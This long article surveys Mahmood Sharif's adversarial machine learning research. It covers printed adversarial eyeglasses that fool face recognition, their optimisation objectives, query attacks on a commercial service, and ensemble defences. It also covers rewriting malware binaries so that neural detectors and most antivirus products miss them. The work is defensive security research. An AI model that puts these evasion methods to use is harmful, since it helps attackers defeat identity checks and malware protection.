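# Mahmood Sharif on machine learning models as targets of attack

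## Who Sharif is and what the view claims

Mahmood Sharif is a computer security researcher at Tel Aviv University who studies how attackers mislead machine learning models and how defenders can stop them. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 and spent about two years in research groups at the software companies NortonLifeLock and VMware. According to the university's profile *Prof. Mahmood Sharif*, he joined the Tel Aviv faculty in October 2021 and became an associate professor in July 2025. He leads the university's PLUS (Privacy, Learning, Usability, and Security) Group.

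Much of Sharif's work is in adversarial machine learning, the study of models under attack. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently showed how to systematically find adversarial examples for neural networks, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. Sharif's doctoral thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them* (2019), shows a photograph of a lion that a network recognises with 99 per cent confidence, next to a copy that the same network labels a pelican with 97 per cent confidence. The two images are so similar that subtracting one from the other leaves an almost entirely black picture.

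Sharif's papers approach such failures from computer security and make three claims. A machine learning model, like other software, needs a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The threat model should include the attacker's real constraints, even awkward ones such as having no control over the camera. A claim of robustness, meaning that a model keeps giving correct outputs under a specified attack, is only as reliable as the attack used to test it.

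These claims are a reconstruction from papers that Sharif wrote with co-authors, and he might well divide them differently. A security engineer could say that the view treats the model as part of a system's attack surface (all the points at which an attacker can influence the system), though that phrase has not been traced to Sharif. The closest thing to a statement in his own voice is the abstract of a talk at the Technion in Haifa, *The Security of Machine Learning in the Real World*, in which Sharif (2020) wrote that the practical implications of attacks under real-world constraints had "remained largely unknown".

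### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that without a threat model a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If nobody has said what the attacker may do, the defender can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope. If the attacker may do anything, she can rewrite the model's weights and defeat every defence.

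In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) described a threat model for face recognition. Their attacker arrives after training has finished, so she cannot tamper with the training data. She knows the system's architecture and parameters but can change only its input. She wants the system to mistake her either for a particular person or for anyone else. Researchers call changing the inputs to a trained model in this way an evasion attack.

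In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. A black-box attacker can only observe outputs, so she mainly either queries the model repeatedly, refining the input each time, or builds the attack on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. Sharif's thesis also includes a grey-box attacker, who may know the general design of the model and its defence but not the exact parameters. The reason for granting white-box access is Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that one should assume the enemy knows how the mechanism works, because nobody can count on keeping it secret. Carlini and colleagues add that a defence which survives white-box attack also survives black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

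Ordinary accuracy tests assume a far weaker opponent. Sharif and colleagues note that developers of face recognition have traditionally evaluated their systems against "zero-effort attackers", people who make no attempt to fool the system. Such a test measures how often the model errs on pictures that nobody designed to fool it, so it can miss failures that an attacker could find by searching for them. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails on one random input in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure.

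None of this is unique to machine learning. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), a paper by other researchers, argues that systems security already copes with erratic bugs and with code bases too large to interpret, so its established practices should help with models too.

The attacker's search is an optimisation problem. Let x be the input, say an image, and r the change she adds to it. Following one of the 2013 papers, Sharif and colleagues write the problem as

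$$\arg\min_r \; \big( |f(x+r) - h_t| + \kappa\,|r| \big)$$

with every pixel value of x + r kept between 0 and 1. Here f(x + r) is the model's output, a list of probabilities with one entry for each class. The list h_t has a 1 for the class the attacker wants and a 0 everywhere else. Making the first term small therefore pushes the model towards the chosen wrong answer, and making the second term small keeps the change slight. The constant κ sets how much of one goal she will trade for the other. She can solve the problem with gradients, which give the direction in which to nudge each pixel. Neural networks supply them readily, because training also depends on gradients.

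The value of a test depends on how hard the attacker searches. One of the 2013 groups looked for the smallest change that would fool the model, while the other looked for changes that would make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. In his thesis, Sharif judges the high-confidence attack better suited to security because the worst case is what matters there. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, observe that accuracy measured under the best available attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robustness, since a better attack can lower that accuracy but never raise it.

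Defences have repeatedly failed for this reason. The thesis describes how one group trained a second network to detect adversarial examples using the first network's internal activity. Two other researchers then evaded the detector with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The original evaluation had tested the detector against different attacks.

### Measuring a small change

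The formula leaves open how to measure |r|, the size of the change. Most researchers use an Lp-norm:

$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |r_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

If a four-pixel image is changed by (3, 0, −4, 0), the L2-norm of the change is its straight-line distance, √(9 + 16) = 5. The L∞-norm is the largest change to any one pixel, 4, and the L0-norm is the number of altered pixels, 2. Changing all four pixels by 2 gives a lower L2-norm (4) and L∞-norm (2) but a higher L0-norm (4), so which change is smaller depends on the norm.

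A norm-bounded test fixes a norm and a budget ε, then checks whether the model gives the same answer for every input within ε of the original. A common budget for colour images is 8/255 under L∞, which lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The reasoning is that changes this small cannot alter what a person sees, so they should not alter the model's answer.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a small norm of the difference between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. The argument against necessity came from earlier work. Slightly rotating or shifting a picture changes many pixel values, so the norm is large, yet a person sees the same object and a network may not. The paper's new argument was that a small norm is not sufficient, because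 a change within the norm limit can make people see something else in the picture. An attacker who makes such a change has not exposed a difference between human and machine, since both now give a new answer.

To test this, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States (the abstract says 299, but the groups add up to 399). Each person labelled images from one of three sets: unaltered originals, attacked versions designed to look as much like the originals as possible, or attacked versions with changes of similar size under the same norm but designed to look different from the originals. The attacks targeted two of the most resistant networks then known, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

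| Norm and size of change | Images per set | Participants | Correct labels: originals | Correct labels: attack designed to escape notice | Correct labels: attack designed to look different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | up to 75 digits | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, distance of 6 | 100 photographs | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, at most 0.1 per pixel value | 100 photographs | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

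The striking result came from digit images, which a member of the team edited by hand in a photo editor, checking the network's output and trying to change as few pixels as possible. The edits changed an average of 4.48 per cent of the pixels, about 35 out of 784, slightly fewer than the automated attack changed. People then recognised the original digit 3 per cent of the time, and a majority vote got none of the edited images right.

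The photograph results deserve more caution because they depend on the budget. An L∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 that Sharif used in his thesis for the same collection of photographs. Even the version designed to escape notice cut people's accuracy from 91 to 79 per cent, which suggests that the budget was generous. The authors concede that a lower threshold might make it impossible to fool people, but that it might also stop the attacks from working on the network. The study therefore undermines the habit of borrowing a budget from earlier papers and assuming that nobody can see a change within it, though it does not show that every budget fails.

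Later work supports the general point. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment in which no pixel norm matched people's judgements of when two images become just noticeably different. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses 40 human evaluators to check for the opposite failure, in which a small change alters the digit people read without changing the model's answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that when such changes fit inside the budget, a defender faces a trade-off between the two failures, because training a model to ignore every change within too wide a budget makes it ignore some that matter.

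Nobody had a good replacement for the norms. Sharif and colleagues considered structural similarity, a standard score of how alike two images are, but found that it could also mislead. When they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, the altered picture scored 0.95 out of 1 against the original. The original with some random noise added scored lower, at 0.87, though it plainly still showed the same person. They advised continuing to use such measures alongside studies with human subjects.

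### Control over the input

Another objection, which Sharif treats in his thesis as perhaps more important, is that norm-bounded attacks usually assume that the attacker can set every pixel to an exact value. Someone standing in front of a camera controls her appearance, but the lighting, the distance and the camera also affect the pixel values. Sharif therefore concludes in the thesis abstract that such attacks have "limited practical implications" from the standpoint of computer security.

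Sharif argues that adversarial examples pose a practical threat to machine learning systems in use, that a general framework can generate them even when the qualities they need are hard to specify, and that groups of deliberately diverse models can help resist them better than earlier defences. The evidence for a practical threat comes from printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and altered programs that evade malware detectors.

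Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a similar argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, published in July 2018. They complained that papers on defences had mostly studied "toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern, and asked what real attackers must preserve. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright filter and keep the match watchable, but has no reason to hide the changes. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, and his viewers will put up with it. Other attackers must avoid arousing suspicion or must keep malware working, and some face no constraint on the input. A person must be unable to tell the altered input from the original only in the narrowest of the cases they list.

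### Why keep the norms at all

Defenders of norm bounds mostly accept these criticisms, but reply that a norm bound gives a simple test that everyone can run in the same way and that a secure model should at least pass. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited", but hold that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Mangal and colleagues, including Matt Fredrikson, who sat on Sharif's thesis committee, call it a minimal requirement for using models where security is critical. They add that because a norm is mathematically precise, it is sometimes possible to prove that no change within the bound alters the model's answer. Nobody can prove this for all images that "look similar", because nobody can precisely define that set.

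Comparability matters in a field where so many defences have failed on re-examination. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, ranks defences under fixed norms and budgets, and includes a warning that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe robustness within a norm bound as "necessary" but "not sufficient", and report that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved. Research on it continues in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, which appeared in October 2026 and cites the 2018 study.

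The reply is good, with two qualifications. First, a norm bound is a sensible minimum only if the budget is small enough that people still see the same thing, and the digit experiment shows how easily a conventional-looking budget can break that condition. Second, inferring failure in practice from failure on a norm-bounded test is an empirical bet, which Carlini and colleagues acknowledge with the "almost" in "almost certainly". An attacker who can set each pixel may find failures that an attacker who can only change what she wears cannot. Sharif's own practice is closer to the reply than his criticism might suggest, since he tested the defence in his thesis against both norm-bounded attacks and adversarial eyeglasses. He objects to stopping at the norm-bounded test, and the strength of that objection depends on whether attackers with much less control over the input can still succeed.

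## Face recognition: attacks that must work in the physical world

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif and colleagues tested whether an attacker who controls only her own appearance can fool a face-recognition system. The attack also had to go unnoticed by bystanders and by guards watching the camera feed. They distinguish two goals, dodging (passing for anyone but herself) and impersonation (passing for one particular person).

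They began with an attacker who has far more control than that and can change any pixel of the face in a digital photograph. The target was a network that other researchers had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities. Every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel on the scale of 0 to 255. But when the team printed a pattern and scanned it back in, printing and scanning added an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than thirteen times the change the attack relied on. The team judged such attacks "far from practical", because nobody can apply makeup that precisely and printing errors would obscure the changes.

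### Building the constraints into the search

The team's solution was to confine the change to a pair of glasses and let it be as strong as necessary. An ordinary inkjet printer produced the front of the frames on glossy paper for about 22 cents, and the wearer stuck the printout onto real frames. The glasses covered about 6.5 per cent of the image. To find a pattern for impersonation, the attacker solves

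$$\arg\min_r \; \Big(\sum_{x \in X} \text{softmaxloss}(f(x+r),\, c_t)\Big) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

Here r is the pattern on the frames, X is a set of photographs of the attacker and c_t is the person she wants to pass for. The classification loss, softmaxloss, is low when the network assigns a high probability to c_t. An attacker cannot exactly repeat a pose and expression, so the attack sums the loss over all the photographs to find a pattern that works across them. Glasses also slip, so at each step of the search the program shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees. For dodging, the attacker instead maximises the loss for her own identity.

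TV stands for total variation, a penalty for uneven colour:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A pixel that differs by 3 from the one below it and by 4 from the one to its right adds 5 to the total. Cameras don't capture abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels well, so a pattern that depends on them may fail once someone wears it. Smooth patches of colour also look more natural.

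NPS, the non-printability score, accounts for the printer, which cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. For a pixel of colour p̂, the score multiplies together its distances from each colour in a printable palette P:

$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

The product of a pixel's distances from the printable colours is zero if the pixel matches any of them. The team made the palette of printable colours by printing a colour chart, photographing it and reducing the result to 30 representative colours. They set the weights κ₁ and κ₂ to 0.15 and 0.25, which worked well, but they could not try many alternatives because a search could take more than four hours on a laptop.

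The 2013 formula had a term, κ|r|, that kept the overall change small. This formula drops that term and does not limit how far the colours may depart from the original image, because an onlooker will notice only a pair of bright glasses. The new penalties reflect what a printer and a camera can do and, more loosely, what an onlooker will accept.

### What the wearers achieved

To test the printed frames, the team needed networks that could recognise the wearers, so they retrained the last layers of the celebrity network to make two new ones, one for 10 people and one for 143. Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer, the first three authors, wore the frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs.

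| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Taken for target | Taken for target with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97% | Sharif | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | Sharif (larger frames) | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
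| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Sharif was the hardest person to disguise from the smaller network. None of his photographs with the standard frames fooled it. He was the only one of its ten people who wore glasses in the training photographs, and the authors suspect that the network associated glasses with him. Frames that covered 10 per cent of the image let him avoid recognition in 80 per cent of photographs, but they were easier to notice.

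The last column matters for security because an operator can reject any match below a confidence threshold. The team chose thresholds that still accepted about 92 per cent of legitimate matches. The authors suggest that a success rate of one in six might be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts, but at these thresholds the success rates of both weak impersonations fell to zero.

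All these percentages come from a handful of attempts. Thirty photographs of one man in one pair of glasses show how reliably that pair works as he moves his head, but they are weak evidence of how often a new attacker would succeed. Sharif and his co-authors acknowledge that a street camera, where the attacker controls neither the light nor the distance, would be harder to fool.

The wearers also knew the networks' internals. To test an attack without that knowledge, the team targeted Face++, a commercial service that returned only its three best guesses with confidence scores. Their program started with 25 random glasses patterns and moved them step by step towards whichever had come closest to the target. If the target was not among the three guesses, the program first aimed for an intermediate person. It succeeded in all four impersonations the team tried. The average number of queries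 ranged from 25 to 134, so a limit on queries would have to be very strict to stop the attack. The team added these glasses only to digital images and never printed them.

### Glasses that look like glasses

Smooth colours proved a poor measure of whether glasses look normal. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) describe several failed attempts to define inconspicuous glasses with a formula, including one that favoured symmetrical patterns. They used examples instead, collecting thousands of pictures of glasses from the web to train a pair of networks. One network, the generator, draws patterns for frames, and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell those patterns from real designs. The generator learns to make patterns that both pass as real to the discriminator and fool the face recogniser. In the experiments,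 realism got a quarter of the weight and fooling the recogniser got the rest.

With printed eyeglass frames and four face-recognition networks, the new method raised the average dodging rate from 67 to 97 per cent, and the average impersonation rate from 31 to about 70 per cent. The dodging comparison is fair, but the impersonation comparison overstates the improvement, because the team replaced the target at random whenever an attempt failed and went through 22 targets to get 12 results. One of those 12 counted as a success although the network identified the wearer as the target in only 3 per cent of video frames. In four of the 12, no video frame passed the confidence threshold.

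Other results address the narrow conditions of the 2016 tests. When the researchers varied the light from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop and modelled its effect on the printed colours, dodging still succeeded in 96 per cent of frames. Without the lighting model, one wearer's average fell from 88 to 40 per cent. In digital tests, ten pairs of glasses designed using photographs of 100 people let more than 90 per cent of the remaining people dodge. Glasses made for one type of network worked less well on another, where between 20 and 52 per cent of the printed attacks carried over.

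Sharif and colleagues also tested whether people took the frames for real ones. They showed 301 participants in the United States a mixture of real and adversarial patterns, all on frames of the same shape, and asked them to mark each as real or generated by an algorithm. Participants marked as real 61 per cent of the real designs, 45 per cent of the new patterns made for printing and 34 per cent of those made by the 2016 method. The most convincing 14 per cent of the new printable patterns did as well as the more convincing half of the real designs. Unlike a passer-by, the participants were looking for fakes, but they saw only flat images on a screen, not a person wearing the glasses.

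### Infrared cameras and later attacks

Many access-control systems, including Apple's Face ID and Microsoft's Windows Hello, use near-infrared cameras, which work in the dark. Infrared images vary less with lighting and have one channel instead of three colour channels, so they could plausibly give an attacker less to exploit. *Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) tested this by adapting the printed glasses to infrared, with greys in place of colours. Against six research models, three wearers dodged recognition in 98 per cent of photographs on average and impersonated their targets in 78 per cent.

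One of the six models had undergone adversarial training with altered patches on faces. The average success rate for impersonation against it fell to 37 per cent across three wearers, one of whom succeeded in all ten photographs while the other two had one success between them. Dodging still worked 97 per cent of the time. The tests again took place in a single room, and the authors did not attack the commercial products. As an immediate remedy, Cohen and Sharif suggest having a person check that nobody is wearing accessories, which they admit is relatively expensive.

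Newer networks than those of 2016 remain vulnerable, and researchers have reduced what the attacker needs to know. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) describes a patch for infrared systems that succeeded in 82 per cent of physical tests on average, compared with 64 per cent for earlier methods. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) demonstrates printed patches that evade recognition without access to the model's internals, though again in a controlled environment. Other groups have used stickers, make-up and projected light. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), which reviews this work, finds the newer physical attacks more robust and more likely to transfer between models, but notes that they often require special equipment, manufacturing or a separate search for each person.

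### Why not just wear a mask?

Inconvenience matters because an attacker can choose any method that works. Someone who wants to avoid a camera can pull up a scarf, and someone who wants to unlock another person's phone can try holding up a photograph. In his Stanford University doctoral thesis, *Measuring and enhancing the security of machine learning*, Tramèr (2021) argued that researchers had overstated the security implications of adversarial examples for many applications. He found one realistic case, the evasion of online content moderation, where the attacker submits a digital file and doesn't have to deal with a printer or camera.

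Sharif's papers contain evidence for this objection. When the 2016 team tried randomly coloured glasses on Face++, dodging worked for several images without any optimisation. In 2019, generated glasses that were not designed to deceive caused one network to misidentify people 27 per cent of the time. The team had to retrain their networks on faces with glasses before attacks on them would be a meaningful test. An attacker may not need optimisation to fool a system without such retraining.

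Sharif and colleagues reply that crude disguises attract attention. Heavy make-up may defeat a bank's surveillance system, but people in the bank will notice it and can call the police. A person in unremarkable glasses passes a casual inspection, and if the system fails to recognise her, she can blame the machine. They also consider benign users, such as a shopper who does not want stores to track her face and wants to be able to deny that she tried to prevent it. They add that systems can often catch masks and photographs through liveness detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera.

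How good the reply is depends on who is watching. Staff at an airport checkpoint would notice a scarf over the face, but they might not notice an attack that looks like ordinary eyewear. A thief can unlock a stolen phone with nobody watching, and the 2019 paper concedes that inconspicuousness may not matter there. The simple disguise is surely the better choice for dodging recognition on a crowded street in winter, when many people cover their faces.

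The evidence for the reply is also weaker than the evidence that the glasses work. The 2016 study did not test whether people would notice the frames, and the later study found that participants accepted such patterns only slightly more than half as often as real designs. The eyeglass experiments also did not include liveness detection, so they don't show whether an impersonator in printed frames would get past a system that stops a mask. The better glasses of 2019 strengthen the case, but a test with guards and live wearers would be more informative than another comparison of error rates.

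The experiments still show that an attack can succeed even when the attacker cannot set individual pixels. In the discussion section of their 2016 paper, Sharif and his coauthors wrote that adding machine learning to a system "increases the attack surface", and recommended adopting only algorithms that resist evasion. The observation follows from their results, but the recommendation is harder to defend as a general rule, since a defender with a limited budget may do better to block photographs and masks before printed glasses.

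### A defence built on disagreement

Even so, a defender who has dealt with the easy attacks will want a recogniser that resists the harder ones. The defence in Sharif's thesis, which also appeared as *$n$-ML* (2019), borrows from n-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system runs all the versions and compares their outputs to expose errors that only some of them make. Separately trained neural networks offer less of this protection, because an input that fools one often fools another in the same way. Sharif therefore trains the networks so that their outputs differ when someone attacks them.

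The training begins with a collection of adversarial examples, each made to push ordinary networks towards a particular wrong class. Every network in the group then receives its own random reshuffling of the classes, d, in which no class keeps its place. It learns by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,c_x)\in D} \text{Loss}(x,c_x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{(\tilde x,c_t)\in \tilde D} \text{Loss}(\tilde x, d[c_t])$$

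The left-hand term trains the network to label the ordinary images in D correctly. The right-hand term takes each attacked image x̃, altered so that networks classify it as c_t, and trains the network to label it d[c_t] instead. The constant λ balances the two terms. In one example from the thesis, ordinary networks label an altered image of a horse as a bird, while the retrained network labels it as a ship but still labels the original image as a horse.

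Because each network has a different reshuffling, an attack that would have misled them all in the same way leads them to vote for different answers. The system gives an answer only if enough networks agree, and otherwise flags the input as adversarial. Requiring more networks to agree catches more attacks but also rejects more legitimate inputs.

On small colour photographs, nine such networks labelled 94.5 per cent of ordinary images correctly and stopped every attack the tester had built on undefended substitute networks. A leading model hardened by adversarial training labelled 87 per cent correctly and failed to stop 14 per cent of the attacks. When the attacker had full knowledge of the networks, the new defence clearly outperformed the other defences on traffic signs but only roughly matched the best of them on digits and colour photographs.

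Faces were harder to defend, as Sharif found when he tested the defence on a system that recognised ten people, using 30 photographs with digitally added glasses. For each photograph, the attacker could try 432 patterns and needed only one to work. Nine networks stopped 29 of the 30 attempts when the attacker was unaware of the defence, and 17 when she knew its design and practised on her own copy. When she had full knowledge, she faced 18 networks, which stopped 14 attempts. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, this last figure is the one that counts. The attacker still succeeded more than half the time, but she had fooled the undefended network every time. Sharif expects printed glasses to do worse than digital ones.

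The defence needs more computing time, since 18 networks took between 5 and 16 times as long as one, and Sharif had tested it only against the kinds of change used in its training. In his view, its most notable weakness is that each network needs a different reshuffling of the classes, and a system with few classes has few reshufflings. With only two classes, as in a malware detector that sorts programs into malicious and harmless, the only reshuffling is to swap them, so no two networks can be trained to disagree.

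## Malware detection: attacks that must keep a program working

A malware author controls every byte of the file she sends, so she avoids the problems with light, printers and cameras that the wearer of printed glasses faced. But the altered file must still run and do its damage. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) notes that this field faces "a real live adversary" in the person who writes the malware, and that applying attack methods to malware is not trivial.

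Sharif's work on malware concerns static detection, which judges a program without running it. The detectors he and his co-authors attacked are neural networks that read a file's raw bytes, so no expert has to choose which features matter. In *Malware Bytes*, Holt and Raff (2024) call the "surprising effectiveness" of this approach one of the main findings of a decade's work on classifying files.

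Changing a pixel in an image from 82 to 83 makes it slightly brighter, and nobody will see the difference. Bytes in a program, however, are codes rather than amounts. In the Windows programs that the team studied, 82 can make the processor save the contents of one register (a slot for a number in use), and 83 those of another. Changing that byte by 1 may corrupt a calculation or crash the program, and no Lp-norm can distinguish a harmless change from a fatal one. Gradients are also less useful than they are for images. They can show which byte values would make the detector less likely to flag a file, but an attacker who simply followed them would probably end up with a file that does not run.

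### Rewriting a program without changing what it does

In *Optimization-Guided Binary Diversification to Mislead Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (2019), Sharif, Lucas and colleagues searched for ways to mislead detectors using only changes that preserve a program's behaviour. Keane Lucas of Carnegie Mellon is the first author of the published version, *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2021). The team borrowed two techniques that defenders use to rewrite programs so that an exploit designed for one copy will not work on another. One replaces instructions in place with equivalents, such as subtracting −16 instead of adding 16. The other, displacement, moves stretches of code elsewhere in the file. An optimisation procedure then chose among the possible rewrites by their effect on the detector.

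To check that the rewritten programs still worked, the team tested ten harmless ones by hand, ran a rewritten stress-testing tool, and observed ten pieces of rewritten malware in an isolated environment, where they contacted the same hosts and accessed the same files as before. This is a small sample, and the team later found a fault in its code that might have broken some programs. Fixing the fault made no noticeable difference to the attack's success.

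The team attacked three neural networks. It trained two of them, AvastNet and MalConv, on a collection of 278,316 Windows files, and used a third, Endgame, that other researchers had already trained. It set each detector to flag one harmless file in a thousand by mistake, a rate typical of antivirus companies. At that setting, AvastNet and MalConv caught 95 and 96 per cent of unaltered malware, respectively. The collection is somewhat easier to classify than files in real use, because it includes only files that more than 40 antivirus products had flagged as malicious or that none had.

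The team made 200 randomly rewritten variants of each of 100 malicious programs, and at most four of these programs got past any one detector. An attacker who used the guided search, knew the network fully and could enlarge the file by 5 per cent succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts against MalConv and 95 per cent against AvastNet. An attacker who could only submit files and see the estimated probability that they were malicious succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts against MalConv, 87 per cent against AvastNet and 56 per cent against Endgame.

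The team also submitted rewritten malware to VirusTotal, a service that then ran each file through 68 commercial antivirus products. The team had designed these files to fool its own networks and Endgame, and knew nothing about how the commercial products worked internally.

| Version of the malware | Products that detected it (median, out of 68) |
|---|---|
| Original | 55 |
| Compressed with a popular packing tool | 59 |
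| Rewritten at random | 43 |
| Rewritten by the guided attack | 33 to 36 |

One well-known product, whose maker advertises machine learning, failed to flag 85 per cent of the files from one version of the attack. That was the worst result among dozens of products, and the medians are more informative. The guided search had a real effect on the medians, but random rewriting accounts for more than half of the fall from 55. Many products apparently relied on something more brittle than a neural network, such as stored signatures of known malware.

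### Defences that looked good at first

An earlier attack by other researchers added misleading bytes to parts of the file that never run. It fooled the same networks about as often, but a defender can blank out those parts before classification. When Lucas and colleagues did this, the earlier attack's success rate mostly fell below 15 per cent, while that of displacement stayed above 90 per cent. Putting every program into a standard form before classification cut the success rate of in-place rewriting against Endgame from 62 to 3 per cent. Lucas and colleagues expected an attacker to get round a similar clean-up for displacement by disguising the inserted code.

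Hiding a random quarter of the instruction bytes from the detector seemed more promising. It cut the attack's success rate from between 83 and 100 per cent to between 0 and 20 per cent, with only a slight loss of accuracy. When the group tried the defence again two years later on its larger collection of files, it cut the success rate of the displacement attack only from 86 to 65 per cent. The share of ordinary malware that the detector caught, at one false alarm in a thousand, also fell from 96 to 56 per cent. The two tests used different files and different measures of accuracy, and the second measure is closer to what an antivirus company needs.

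The 2021 paper therefore advised against relying on machine learning alone. Its rewrites don't change what a program does, so a system that runs the program in isolation and monitors it should detect the same behaviour as before the rewrite.

### Training on attacks

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences against twelve attacks and found that most of those adapted from image classification worked poorly on malware. The exception was adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. The defender looks for model parameters θ that solve

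$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\lambda \max_{x' \in P(x)} L(f(x',\theta),\,y) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\, L(f(x,\theta),\,y)\Big]$$

The loss L is high when the model f gives a wrong answer. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the most damaging version x′ from P(x), the set of versions of x she can produce. The weight λ, often 0.5, balances attacked inputs against ordinary ones. The threat model determines P(x), which for images is usually everything within a norm bound, whereas for malware it is every program that does the same thing as x.

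Nobody can list all those programs, so a defender has to run actual attacks, which are slow. In 2021, an in-place rewrite took an average of 4,424 seconds. An attacker needs only one success, but a defender needed 220,000 attacked files for a single pass through the training data, which would have taken about 31 years at that speed.

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues cut this time to between one and ten days by speeding up the code, spreading the work over 13 servers and stopping each attack after at most ten rounds instead of 200. Training on these shortened attacks still protected MalConv against the full versions. In the best cases, the attacks' success rate fell from 90 to 5 per cent for displacement, from 26 to 6 per cent for in-place rewriting, and from 84 to 30 per cent for an attack that appends bytes to the end of the file.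 Training on random rewrites helped much less, lowering displacement's success rate only to 78 per cent.

Each of those results comes from a model tested on the same attack it was trained on. A model trained on all three attacks did nearly as well against each, but it caught 91 per cent of ordinary malware, compared with 96 per cent for the original model. The team then tested the model on changes it had not been trained on, such as renaming or adding sections of the file. It correctly identified 49 per cent of these files, up from 23 per cent before this training.

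### How the choice of attack changes the verdict

A year later Lucas, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, scored each model by the attack that hurt it most:

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \max_a s_a$$

where s_a is the success rate of attack a. The table gives these scores for MalConv under several kinds of training. The displacement and appending columns are for attacks that may enlarge the file by 5 per cent.

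| Training | In-place rewriting succeeds | Displacement succeeds | Appending succeeds | Robustness | Ordinary malware caught | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 26% | 99% | 95% | 1% | 96% | – |
| In-place rewriting | 7% | 88% | 94% | 6% | 96% | 341 days |
| Displacement | 13% | 11% | 71% | 29% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appending | 19% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 87% | 6 days |
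| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 67% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 83% | 96% | 11 days |

The undefended network is 74 per cent robust against in-place rewriting but 1 per cent robust against displacement, so testing it with in-place rewriting alone would overstate its robustness. Training a network on in-place rewriting took almost a year of computing time. That network is 93 per cent robust against in-place rewriting but 6 per cent robust against attacks that append bytes.

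A weak search can also make a model look more robust than it is, even when the tester has picked the right kind of attack. Attacks on image classifiers commonly take a step towards the wrong answer and then trim the change back to the permitted size. In *Constrained Gradient Descent* (2022), Lin, Lucas and colleagues, including Sharif, instead built the size limit into the objective, so that the search works towards a wrong answer and a permitted change at the same time. Their attack succeeded more often than the leading ones of the time, so earlier tests had overstated how robust the same models were.

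A test can also measure an attacker's success against the wrong targets. Suppose a face-recognition system guards an office with 100 staff, three of whom can open the safe, and an attacker can pass for exactly those three. If a test picks her targets at random, she will fail 97 per cent of the time, even though she can always open the safe. A test that counts any misidentification can overstate the danger, because it includes cases where the system mistakes an attacker for someone who can't open the safe. *Group-based Robustness* (2024), by Lin, Sharif and others, proposes measuring how well a model resists attacks that start from one chosen set of classes and aim for any class in another. In the example, the second set is the three people who can open the safe, and the system's robustness is zero.

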